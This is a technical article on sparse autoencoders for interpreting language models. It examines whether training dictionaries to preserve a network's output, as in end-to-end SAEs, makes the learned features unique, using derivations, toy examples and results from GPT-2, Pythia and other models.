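# Training sparse dictionaries to preserve a network's computation, and whether this fixes the decomposition

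## Sparse dictionaries and when a decomposition is unique

Sparse dictionary learning rewrites the internal state of a neural network as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, apply it mostly to language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The usual version trains the dictionary only to copy the network's internal state accurately while using few directions at a time. Other versions train it to preserve what the network computes next, either the model's predictions or the output of one of its layers. Researchers hope this will produce directions that matter to the computation. It is a separate and harder question whether this training also determines which directions are learned when many sets would do equally well.

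### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, processes text in layers. After each layer, the state at each token is a vector of numbers called the activation vector, which has 768 entries in GPT-2 small. Individual entries rarely have a single meaning, and one neuron often responds in unrelated contexts. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, with a direction in activation space for each concept and only a few concepts active at a time. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

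A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to recover such directions. From an activation vector $a$ it computes

$$f(a)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a+b_e),\qquad \hat a=\sum_i f_i(a)\,d_i+b_d .$$

The left-hand formula, the encoder, multiplies $a$ by the matrix $W_e$, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero. The right-hand formula, the decoder, adds up the directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its activation $f_i(a)$. A feature is one learned unit of this dictionary, with an encoder direction that determines when it is active and a decoder direction that it adds to the output. The decomposition is the full set of features with their activations, whereas $\hat a$ is the sum they produce. Features usually far outnumber dimensions. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, started with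 46,080 features for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small.

Their baseline is a local SAE, which learns only from its own layer. Training minimises

$$\|a-\hat a\|_2^2+\phi\sum_i f_i(a),$$

the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty that pushes most activations to zero. The coefficient $\phi$ sets the price of activity. The decoder directions must have length one, since otherwise training could escape the penalty with tiny activations and long directions. A TopK SAE has no penalty at all. It keeps the $k$ largest activations at each token, sets the rest to zero, and learns from the reconstruction error.

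The average number of features active per token is the L0, the standard measure of sparsity. To measure damage to the network, researchers put $\hat a$ in place of $a$ and run the remaining layers. A language model's cross-entropy loss is the average negative log-probability that it gave to the token that really came next, and the cross-entropy loss increase is how much worse this becomes with the dictionary's output in place. GPT-2 small has a loss of 3.139 on the evaluation text of Braun and colleagues; one of their local SAEs, in the middle of the network and with an L0 of 69.4, raised it by 0.145. The KL divergence compares two whole probability distributions,

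$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

and equals zero only when they are the same. It therefore registers a change in the probability of any token in the vocabulary, where the cross-entropy loss depends only on the one that followed. Finally, the Jacobian of a function is the matrix of its partial derivatives, which gives the change in each output for a small change in each input.

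### The sum, the outputs and the features

A dictionary can be right in three ways. Its sum $\hat a$ can be close to $a$. It can be output-faithful, meaning that the network's predictions hardly change when $\hat a$ replaces $a$. And its individual features can each correspond to something the network represents. The usual scores measure only the first two, but people who use SAEs to explain a model usually need the third.

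The size of a reconstruction error does not determine its effect on the network's outputs. If the Jacobian of the later layers maps some direction to nearly zero, small errors along it barely change the outputs, while errors of the same size along a sensitive direction can change them substantially. Even an exact reconstruction does not determine which features are used. Take a plane and a dictionary of four unit vectors in it: $e_1=(1,0)$, $e_2=(0,1)$, $p=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $q=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The activation $(2,1)$ equals $2e_1+e_2$, $\tfrac{3}{\sqrt2}\,p+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,q$, and $e_1+\sqrt2\,p$. Each of these uses two features and has no error, so a TopK loss with $k=2$ is the same for all three. An L1 penalty favours $e_1+\sqrt2\,p$, whose feature activations have the smallest total, but this preference depends only on geometry and not on how the network later uses the vector.

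A decomposition is identifiable if the objective and the data determine it up to reordering and rescaling of the features. These two exceptions are harmless because reordering the features, or doubling an activation and halving its decoder direction, doesn't change what each feature contributes to the sum.

Classical dictionary learning has exact conditions for uniqueness. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) restates the result that any vector has at most one decomposition into $m$ or fewer features if the spark is greater than $2m$. This holds because subtracting two different decompositions of the same vector would give a combination of at most $2m$ directions that adds up to zero. In the plane above, any three directions are dependent,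 so the spark is 3, which meets the condition for one active feature but not for two.

A real SAE must also learn its dictionary, and it reconstructs imperfectly. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that even a perfectly stable dictionary may not determine which features activate. They constructed a dictionary for which every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different features on some inputs. They also proved that two SAEs must have nearly the same features and activations, up to order and sign, if their reconstruction errors are small, the directions that occur together are close to orthogonal, and the features occur in varied enough combinations.

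Their experiments indicate that practice is still far from those conditions. On synthetic data built from 4,096 known directions, an SAE with a more powerful encoder, negative activations and a penalty on overlapping directions learned almost the same dictionary on every run, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.999 between matched features. An ordinary TopK SAE reached 0.606. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the improved SAE was slightly less consistent across runs than the ordinary one (0.797 against 0.813), although it reconstructed the activations better. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the optimisation is the cause. If so, a better theory of the objective is not enough by itself to produce reproducible features.

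### What data alone cannot settle

Machine learning researchers had met the same difficulty earlier, in work on disentangled representations. They assume that a few independent factors, such as the position and colour of an object in an image, generated the data, and they try to learn a representation in which each coordinate follows one factor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without further assumptions.

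Let $z$ be a vector of two or more independent factors. The theorem states that infinitely many invertible functions $g$ exist for which $g(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, while every entry of the Jacobian of $g$ is nonzero almost everywhere. A change in any one factor then changes every coordinate of $g(z)$. Suppose one model generates images from $z$, and a second model starts from $\hat z=g(z)$, applies $g^{-1}$ and then runs the first model. Both produce the same distribution of images, so no method can determine from the images alone which model generated them. A representation that separates the factors in $z$ mixes those in $\hat z$. The simplest example is a pair of independent standard Gaussian variables. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two independent standard Gaussians, each a mixture of the original two. The theorem also covers distributions without this symmetry,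 such as the uniform.

Experiments in the same work are consistent with this. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets, and random seeds and hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They could not identify the good models without labels for the true factors.

The theorem does not apply directly to SAEs, because it excludes assumptions that rule out solutions in advance. SAEs make two strong assumptions of this kind, that activations are linear sums and that the sums are sparse, which is why uniqueness results such as the spark condition are possible. But Locatello and colleagues called for assumptions about the data as well as the method, so that the solutions a method selects are also the true ones, and sparsity can fail to meet that requirement.

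Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a toy model with 50 known features in 100 dimensions. The features' activations were correlated, and 11 features were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE blended correlated features together and reached a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features under the same limit scored 4.88, so the objective favored an incorrect dictionary over the true one. In a smaller version, they started the SAE at the true solution with an L0 slightly too low, and training moved it away.

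### Using the network itself

We can run the part of a language model that takes the activations as input, whereas we can't rerun the process that generated a collection of photographs. We can replace the activations and record the new predictions, compute Jacobians, or remove a single feature and measure the effect. The activations alone don't contain this information, and it might be what we need to choose between decompositions.

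Braun and colleagues also worried that SAEs may learn more about the dataset's structure than about the network's computation. Larger dictionaries tend to split a feature into several narrower ones. In the limit, a dictionary could contain one feature for every data point, which would allow perfect reconstruction without explaining anything about how the network computes.

A downstream loss is any training loss measured after the dictionary's output has passed through later parts of the network, so training depends on the network's behaviour. The main example is the end-to-end SAE, which learns to leave the model's output distribution unchanged when its output replaces the activations. A transcoder also trains on the network's behaviour, but does so by learning to predict a layer's output from that layer's input. There is reason to doubt that training an end-to-end SAE fixes the decomposition,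 since the later layers receive only $\hat a$, and the three decompositions in the plane all have the same $\hat a$.

### The seed test

We have no list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against, but we can test uniqueness by training the same SAE twice from different random starting weights and comparing the features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs from different random seeds on the same data in the same order. Because features have no natural order, they matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. In an SAE with 131,000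 features on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared. In an SAE with 32,000 features on the much smaller Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and even with nine seeds, about 35% of its features appeared in only one run.

The 30% figure is for one configuration. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell with larger dictionaries and larger $k$, rose with longer training, and was higher with an L1 penalty than with TopK. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) compares three seeds on Pythia-70m using only decoder directions. About 64% of features were stable at $k=64$, 56% at $k=128$ and 3% at $k=256$, where most features had also stopped activating. Both studies used the same data order for every seed, which probably makes seeds easier to match, so independent runs might agree less.

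Features may fail to match across runs for several reasons. Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the loss having many local optima, so two runs may stop in different places even if one solution is best. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found something closer to the example in the plane. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. Roughly half the features reappeared in nearly every run and a tenth in almost none, and about 8% were still unstable after ten billion training tokens. But the unstable features spanned much the same subspace each time, as if each run had ended with different axes for a shared region. In a synthetic model with 100 true features, 20 of them confined to a plane, the other 80 reappeared in almost every run but those 20 did not. The instability may do limited harm in practice, since removing the unstable features from the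 GPT-2 SAEs worsened reconstruction and prediction far less than removing stable ones.

The test also detects failures that interpretability scores can miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable fraction collapsed, but automatic explanations of the features could still score highly.

Agreement between seeds is necessary for a unique solution, because if the training procedure determined the features, two runs would find the same ones. Nelson and colleagues therefore call such agreement a prerequisite for recovering any ground truth. It doesn't prove that the ground truth has been found, since a procedure that returned one fixed dictionary whatever the data would also produce perfect agreement. Shared starting weights can also inflate agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, had been initialised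 with the same random seed, and suspected that this partly explained earlier reports of matching features across its layers. Where the loss itself is lower for blended features, as in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model, several runs could also agree on the blend.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, define statistical identifiability as repeated training giving consistent representations, and structural identifiability as those representations consistently being the correct ones. Both can be measured only in toy models, where the truth is known. In one such model, with 100 true features in 80 dimensions, Wang and colleagues found that ordinary TopK SAEs had an average similarity of 0.572 to each other and 0.479 to the true dictionary. Their own variant, which imposes an order on the features, scored 0.664 and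 0.814.

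## What a loss on the model's output can and cannot distinguish

Much of what a downstream loss can achieve follows from the definitions, without training a dictionary. The three results labelled as derivations below use only calculus and linear algebra, and two small examples with known answers illustrate them.

### Derivation 1: the later layers receive only the sum

Let $M$ be the part of the network after the dictionary. It turns an activation vector into logits, the scores that the softmax function converts into next-token probabilities. A downstream loss has the form

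$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(M(\hat a),M(a))\big],\qquad \hat a=\sum_i f_i(a)\,d_i+b_d,$$

where $\ell$ compares the new result with the original one. It could be the KL divergence, or $M$ could stop at an intermediate layer and $\ell$ could measure the error there. In either case the features appear in $L$ only through $\hat a$. Two dictionaries with the same sum on every input therefore have the same downstream loss, whatever the network computes. Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between tokens, does not change this, because it combines the sums at several positions.

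The gradients have the same limitation. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $\hat a$, then the gradient with respect to the activation of feature $i$ is $g\cdot d_i$. Any change of activations with $\sum_i \Delta f_i\,d_i=0$ leaves the loss unchanged. With 46,080 features and 768 dimensions, the size of the GPT-2 small dictionaries of Braun and colleagues, such changes form a space of at least 45,312 dimensions at every token. The sparsity penalty and the ReLU, rather than the downstream loss, exclude most of these changes, because they would switch on many features or make some activations negative.

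The impossibility theorem of Nelson and colleagues concerns reconstruction, but it also applies to losses on the model's output, for the same reason. Their dictionary contains $k$ orthogonal directions and two extra unit vectors, which are tilted within the plane of the last two directions. Either those two directions or the two extra vectors can produce any point in the plane, so an encoder can swap one pair for the other without changing the sum, and therefore without changing any downstream loss. The construction is artificial, however. All the features lie in a $k$-dimensional space that $k$ orthogonal directions would already cover, and the swap can require negative activations, which a ReLU cannot produce. The theorem proves that a dictionary can leave its activations undetermined, but not that trained dictionaries commonly do.

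To escape the derivation, a loss has to change the features separately, for instance by removing one at a time.

### Example A: two dictionaries with the same sums

Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be orthogonal unit vectors. Half of the activations equal $v_1$ and half equal $v_1+v_2$. For example, $v_1$ could represent "animal" and $v_2$ "dog", since every dog is an animal and $v_2$ never occurs without $v_1$. For now, the decoder has no bias.

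The separate dictionary $\{v_1,v_2\}$ uses one feature on the first half of the data and two on the second, so its L0 is 1.5. The merged dictionary $\{v_1,\,v_1+v_2\}$ uses one feature on every input, so its L0 is 1. Both reconstruct every activation exactly, so every downstream loss is zero for both.

The sparsity penalty therefore determines which dictionary training finds, and both L0 and L1 favour the merged one. For L1, if we scale the merged direction to length one, its activation is $\sqrt2$, and the average total activation is about 1.21, compared with 1.5 for the separate dictionary. Training still finds the merged dictionary, with one feature for "animal that is not a dog" and another for "dog", even if one later neuron in the network reads $v_1$ and another reads $v_2$, so that the separate dictionary matches the neurons.

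The choice of encoder can reverse this result. In the merged dictionary, the feature for $v_1$ must switch off when $v_2$ is present, which an ordinary encoder achieves by reading the direction $v_1-v_2$. A ReLU encoder that has to read along its own decoder directions can't switch the feature off, because $v_1\cdot a$ equals 1 on both halves of the data. The merged dictionary then can't be exact, so only the separate one remains. A TopK encoder with $k=1$ can switch the feature off under the same restriction, because it keeps only the larger of the two scores.

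*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) notes that an SAE's encoder may learn any mapping that lowers the training error, including shortcuts that depend on the training distribution. Here the shortcut relies on $v_2$ never appearing alone.

The sparsest dictionary also depends on the decoder bias and the number of features. If the bias stores $v_1$, a single feature for $v_2$ is enough, and the L0 falls to 0.5 with the same sums as before. If there is no bias and the data also includes inputs equal to $v_2$ alone, so that $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_1+v_2$ each make up a third, the result depends on the number of features. With two features and no negative activations, the merged dictionary can't produce $v_2$, and the sparsest exact solution is the separate dictionary, with an L0 of 4/3. With three features, the dictionary $\{v_1,v_2,v_1+v_2\}$ has an L0 of 1 and is again sparser than the separate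 one.

### Derivation 2: more sums match the output than match the activation

If $\hat a=a$, then $M(\hat a)=M(a)$ and the output loss is zero, so every exact solution of the reconstruction problem is also an exact solution of the output problem. The output problem usually has other solutions too, because different activations can give the same predictions. An output loss alone therefore can't rule out any decomposition that exact reconstruction allows.

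Some of the extra solutions come from the softmax. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, as *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) proves. Others come from layer normalisation, which rescales the activation vector to a standard size before a layer uses it. Shrinking the activation just before the final normalisation therefore barely changes the prediction. Shrinking it earlier in the network can change the prediction more, because later layers add their outputs to the shrunken vector, which changes the proportions of the sum.

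Braun and colleagues measured how much the outputs of their SAEs differed in length from the original activations in GPT-2 small. At layer 6, excluding the first token of each text, the local SAE's output averaged 0.92 times the length of the original activation, and the end-to-end SAE's output averaged 0.31 times. At layer 10 the ratios were 0.91 and 0.15. They attribute the shrinkage to layer normalisation.

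Even with sparsity added, an output loss can leave a continuum of solutions. Suppose that an activation is $(x,y)$, with $x$ and $y$ positive and varying independently, and that the later layers use only $x+y$. Exact reconstruction needs two features. An output loss reaches zero with one feature in any direction $w=(w_1,w_2)$ with $w_1+w_2>0$, because the encoder can set its activation to

$$f=\frac{x+y}{w_1+w_2}.$$

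All these dictionaries have an L0 of 1. With unit-length decoder directions, an L1 penalty on activations leads to $w=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, since that makes $f$ smallest. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and could learn any of them, including $w=(1,0)$, whose decoder direction would suggest that the network uses only $x$. Using one feature is arguably correct here, because the network does not distinguish $x$ from $y$, but we can then learn little from the feature's direction about what the network represents.

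### Derivation 3: small errors count by their effect

Real dictionaries make errors, and an output loss does rank these differently from a reconstruction loss. Let $r=\hat a-a$ be the error and $u=M(\hat a)-M(a)$ the resulting change in the logits. The network's original prediction is $p$, and its prediction with the dictionary in place is $q$. The derivative of $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ with respect to the new logits is $q-p$, which is zero when there is no error. The second derivatives at that point form the matrix

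$$F=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top,$$

so for a small change $\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12u^\top Fu$. To first order $u\approx Jr$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activation. Substituting gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\approx\tfrac12\,r^\top J^\top FJ\,r .$$

The network's curvature adds a term of order $r^2$ to $u$, but this changes the KL divergence only at third order, because the divergence has zero first derivative where the two distributions are equal. Swapping the two distributions gives the same quadratic formula.

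A local SAE minimises $r^\top r$, which treats every direction alike. The formula above instead weights the squared error by downstream sensitivity. $J$ maps the error to a change in the logits, and $u^\top Fu$ is the variance of that change across tokens, weighted by their probabilities $p$. A shift common to all the logits has zero variance, so it does not add to the loss.

An output loss penalizes the same logit error less when the model is confident. For example, suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and an error changes the difference between their logits by 1. The loss is 0.125 if the model gives the tokens equal probability, but about 0.005, some 25 times less, if it gives them 99% and 1%.

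Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, proved an equivalent formula for activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. They found the weighting on GPT-2 small to be far from uniform. To isolate its effect, they replaced the weighting matrix with the identity and steered the model to the same intended change. The unintended change in the predictions, measured as a KL divergence, was larger by a median factor of 1.30 on GPT-2 small, 1.79 on Llama-3-8B and 2.45 on Qwen3-8B. These figures come from steering rather than dictionary training, but they indicate that in real models two errors of equal length can change the predictions by quite different amounts.

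The formula also implies that a weighting that is the same at every token can't make an ambiguous exact decomposition unique, though it may change which approximate solution is best. Write $G=J^\top FJ$, so that $r^\top Gr=\|G^{1/2}r\|^2$. If $G$ were the same at every token, training on the output loss would amount to training a local SAE on the transformed activations $G^{1/2}a$, with decoder directions $G^{1/2}d_i$. An invertible transformation preserves every linear dependence among the directions and creates no new ones, so the spark stays the same. A singular one can add dependences but not remove them, so the spark can fall but not rise. In a real network $G$ varies from token to token, so training is no longer equivalent to training a single local SAE, but the loss at each token still depends only on the error in the sum.

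This analysis holds only for small errors. In the two-token example with equal probabilities, changing the logit difference by 1 gives a true loss of 0.120, close to the formula's 0.125, but changing it by 4 gives 1.33, where the formula gives 2. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which uses the same matrices to find the input tokens that most affect a prediction, also warns that its methods linearise the network and describe only the neighbourhood of the input. The end-to-end SAEs of Braun and colleagues make much larger errors. Their outputs have, on average, 0.31 of the original length, which implies an average error of at least 69% of that length. For such a dictionary, the formula explains what kind of error leaves the loss low, but it can't predict the size of the loss.

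### Example B: which features a small dictionary keeps

Suppose three orthogonal features are always active and each affects a separate output. The sizes in the table are typical activations, which vary independently from input to input. If they were constant, one direction proportional to $(3,2,1)$ would be enough to represent all three features. The dictionary can keep or drop these features but can't merge them. We use the squared output change in place of the KL divergence.

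| Feature | Size | Output change per unit | Reconstruction cost of dropping it | Output cost of dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

With room for two features, a dictionary trained on reconstruction loss keeps features 1 and 2, for a loss of 1. One trained on output loss keeps features 2 and 3, for a loss of 0.09. Each choice has a loss of 9 by the other measure. With room for three, the dictionary can keep every feature and bring both losses to zero, so the two losses no longer favor different features.

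A downstream loss clearly helps when a dictionary is too small or too sparse to represent everything. The loss then determines what the dictionary leaves out, and with an output loss, that is whatever the predictions depend on least.

Braun and colleagues found a direction in GPT-2 small that behaves much like feature 1. It is the first principal component of the activations before layer 10, and it is almost exactly the direction of the very large activations at the first token. At all later tokens, they replaced the component along it with values from other texts. The KL divergence from the original predictions was only 0.01, less than for any other of the first 30 principal components. Their local SAE nevertheless reproduced this component faithfully. In an SAE trained on the KL divergence and on reconstruction at later layers, the input and output along this direction had a correlation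 of 0.996 at the first token but only 0.262 elsewhere. In a map of both dictionaries, the region of features pointing partly away from this direction held 593 features of the local SAE and 2 of the other, so the local SAE had used hundreds of features on a direction with almost no effect on the predictions.

The example also explains why the advantage may shrink as dictionaries grow. Once the errors approach zero, the choice among the remaining decompositions depends on the sparsity rule, the number of features and the form of the encoder, as in Example A.

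On synthetic data, Nelson and colleagues found that allowing negative activations by itself raised the similarity of two runs' dictionaries to 0.935. But the features that the two runs activated on the same input overlapped by only 0.487, measured as the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either. When they kept the learned dictionaries and computed the activations with orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower algorithm that adds features one at a time, the overlap rose to 0.914, so most of the disagreement over which features were active had come from the encoders.

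Adding both the penalty on overlapping directions and the more powerful encoder, which refines its estimate in five steps, brought the overlap to 0.997. On activations from Pythia-160M, the same encoder lowered the overlap from 0.526 to 0.375.

### When sparsity gives a unique answer

If the later layers receive only the sum, the decomposition is unique only if no two sparse sets of activations have the same sum. The classical condition for this, stated earlier, is that the spark of the dictionary is greater than twice the number $m$ of active features. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) likewise states that a lower bound on the spark makes the map from sparse activations to sums one-to-one, and that dictionary learning under this restriction is identifiable up to scaling.

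The condition is easy to satisfy in principle. Any 769 vectors in 768 dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 769, and a dictionary of randomly drawn directions has spark 769 with probability one. Decompositions into up to 384 features are then unique. But computing the spark of a trained dictionary is intractable in general, and the condition assumes exact sums. If some directions are nearly dependent, two quite different decompositions can have almost the same sum, and a small error can make them indistinguishable.

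A checkable substitute is the coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two features. Any $2m$ features are linearly independent if $\mu(2m-1)<1$. (Wang and colleagues, in their work on ordered SAEs, give the weaker inequality $\mu(m-1)<1$. It can't be sufficient, because the four vectors in the plane from the previous section satisfy it for $m=2$ and still give $(2,1)$ three decompositions.)

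With 40 active features, the correct inequality requires every cosine similarity to be below 1/79, or about 0.013. This is impossible for 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, because the Welch bound implies that some pair has a similarity of at least 0.033. The inequality can therefore guarantee uniqueness for at most 15 active features.

These conditions concern the activations for a known dictionary. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* separates this from the question of whether the data determine the dictionary. Classical results show that the data do if they are sparse and varied enough. Example A shows why both the activations and the dictionary must be determined. The separate and the merged dictionary each consist of two independent directions, so each gives unique activations, but both dictionaries fit the data.

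Training must also find the solution. In the toy model of Wang and colleagues, the random true dictionary almost certainly satisfied the spark condition, but ordinary TopK SAEs did not recover that dictionary. They had higher reconstruction error than the ordered version, so they had not reached the best solution.

### A theorem for trained SAEs

The positive result of Nelson and colleagues covers the dictionary and the activations together, and it allows for small errors. It compares two SAEs that use $k$ features per input on the same data, and it assumes the following:

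- **Near-orthogonality.** For any two sets of features that are active on observed inputs, activations $z$ within their union must satisfy $(1-\delta)\|z\|^2\le\|Dz\|^2\le(1+\delta)\|z\|^2$, where $Dz$ is the sum they produce and $\delta<1$. The classical version, the restricted isometry property, demands this of every possible set, and there are far too many to check.
- **Varied combinations.** Every feature must have two observed active sets in which it is the only common member. In Example A, $v_2$ fails this test because it never appears without $v_1$.
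- **Varied strengths.** Within each active set, the activations must fill a region with positive volume, so that they don't all lie on a thin surface.
- **Small error.** Both SAEs must reconstruct every input to within a bound $\epsilon$, which depends on the other quantities.

The two SAEs then nearly agree, up to order and sign, and the remaining differences shrink to zero with $\epsilon$.

In the most favourable case, with $\delta=0$, the theorem requires the error $\epsilon$ to be at most $\zeta/(24\sqrt k)$, where $\zeta$ measures how varied the activations are and can't be much larger than the length of an activation vector. For $k=40$, the error must be less than 1% of that length. The best SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.148 on activations of length one, or a typical error of about 0.38, which is more than fifty times too large.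 The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so a dictionary that misses it could still be stable, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for the SAEs people now train on language models.

After the paper had been accepted, Nelson and colleagues wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak. The proof needs a varied batch of inputs that share an active set in both SAEs, but the original assumption guaranteed this for only one of them. The version above includes the corrected assumption. The computer-checked part starts from a directly stated variety condition, and the step from the volume assumption to that condition has only an ordinary written proof. Nelson and colleagues also do not claim that a dictionary that is unique on one data distribution stays unique on another.

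End-to-end SAEs fall outside the theorem because they need not reconstruct the network's activations. Part of the result could still hold if the later layers act as a fixed matrix $A$. Matching the output then means $ADz\approx Aa$, so the theorem can be applied to the dictionary $AD$, with its columns rescaled to length one. If $AD$ meets the theorem's assumptions, two end-to-end SAEs must agree on their feature activations and on each feature's downstream effect $Ad_i$, up to order and scale. They need not agree on the direction $d_i$, because adding any vector that $A$ sends to zero leaves the effect unchanged. In the network whose output depends only on $x+y$, every exact one-feature dictionary has the same feature activations up to scale, but its decoder direction can be any $(w_1,w_2)$ with $w_1+w_2>0$.

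## Training the dictionary on the model's output distribution

Braun and colleagues introduced the end-to-end SAE in 2024. They wanted a dictionary of functionally important features, meaning features that help to explain the network's behaviour on its training distribution. They expected such a dictionary to need fewer features than a local SAE, and on a small language model it did. But the same experiments showed that matching the output distribution does little to determine which features the dictionary learns, so they tested a second loss that compares the network's intermediate states.

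### The training step

For each batch of text, training goes through five steps:

1. The original network processes the text and gives a next-token distribution $y$ at every position.
2. The SAE reads the activation $a$ at the chosen layer and produces the sum $\hat a$.
3. The sum $\hat a$ replaces $a$ at every position, and the remaining layers run on it to give a second distribution $\hat y$.
4. The loss compares the two distributions and adds an L1 penalty on the feature activations.
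5. Gradients pass back through the remaining layers to the SAE, and only the SAE's weights change.

The loss is

$$L_{\text{e2e}}=\mathrm{KL}(\hat y\,\|\,y)+\phi\sum_i f_i(a).$$

The loss doesn't include the reconstruction error $\|a-\hat a\|^2$. The order of the two distributions matters little when they are close. When they are far apart, this order gives an especially large penalty if $\hat y$ assigns high probability to a token that $y$ gives almost no probability.

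The remaining layers stay frozen because otherwise they could adapt to the dictionary, and the features would then describe a different network. Earlier work on codebook features, a related kind of dictionary, trained the network's weights together with the dictionary to get adequate performance. Braun and colleagues showed this was unnecessary.

Each end-to-end training step needs one pass through the whole network for $y$, another through the later layers for $\hat y$, and a backward pass through those same layers. Training a local SAE needs only the activations. On one GPU, training a local SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2 small took 4 hours 45 minutes, and training an end-to-end SAE took 11 hours 20 minutes. Across the three layers tested, end-to-end training took about 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training.

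### Results on GPT-2 small

Braun and colleagues worked mainly on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, the running sum to which every layer of a transformer adds its output. They inserted the SAE before layer 6 of 12, counting from zero. They trained each SAE, which started with 46,080 features, on 400,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, or about 410 million tokens. They varied the sparsity coefficient to get different trade-offs between L0 and cross-entropy loss increase, then compared SAEs with a similar loss increase. In the table, a feature counts as alive if it activated at least once in 500,000 tokens. The third SAE at each layer was also trained with the loss on later layers, explained below.

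| Layer | SAE | L0 | Alive features | Cross-entropy loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Local | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | End-to-end with later-layer reconstruction | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | End-to-end with later-layer reconstruction | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |
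| 10 | Local | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | End-to-end with later-layer reconstruction | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

At layer 6, the end-to-end SAE needed 27.5 active features per token to match the loss of the local SAE, which used 69.4. With about 40 active features each, the local SAE raised the loss by 0.228 and the end-to-end SAE by 0.099. At any L0 between 50 and 300, both kinds of end-to-end SAE raised the loss less than 45% as much as the local SAE did. Results were similar on TinyStories-1M, a model with a million parameters that writes simple stories.

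The comparison was fair to the local SAE in two respects. Braun and colleagues chose the architecture and training settings to suit the local SAE, then used the same ones for the others. They also checked whether the local SAE just needed more computation, but neither twice as much training text nor a dictionary of 76,800 features noticeably improved it.

However, the increase in cross-entropy loss is a less independent measure of success for end-to-end training, which minimises almost the same quantity, so a low value is expected. Braun and colleagues raised this objection, citing Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They replied that an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible, so it is right to optimise for this directly. Their reply is reasonable if the aim is to find a small set of features from which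 the predictions can be computed, but weaker if the aim is to find out how the network computes them, because the network may compute the same predictions in a different way.

The number of alive features also depends on the learning rate, not only on the loss. When Braun and colleagues raised the learning rate, fewer features stayed alive, and the trade-off between L0 and loss worsened only slightly. The effect appeared stronger for the end-to-end SAEs. The SAE with 15,000 alive features had average gradients about 27 times as large as those of the local SAE, which may partly explain why it had so few.

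### Larger models

Later experiments reproduced the gain in prediction on larger models. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) trained end-to-end SAEs on the KL divergence alone at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with 64 active features per token. On Gemma, an ordinary TopK SAE took 59 hours to bring the patched network's loss down to 2.60 and never reached 2.59. The end-to-end SAE reached 2.60 in 37 hours and 2.57 in 243 hours. On Llama, the end-to-end SAE reached 2.73 in 96 hours and 2.67 in 213 hours, while the ordinary SAE never reached 2.73.

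These times suggest that end-to-end training takes a lot of compute but isn't slow, since it reached the same loss as ordinary training in less time. Chen and colleagues stopped training after more than a week, when the end-to-end SAEs were apparently still improving, and they did not tune the learning rate, so the method may be able to reach a lower loss and train faster than it did in these runs.

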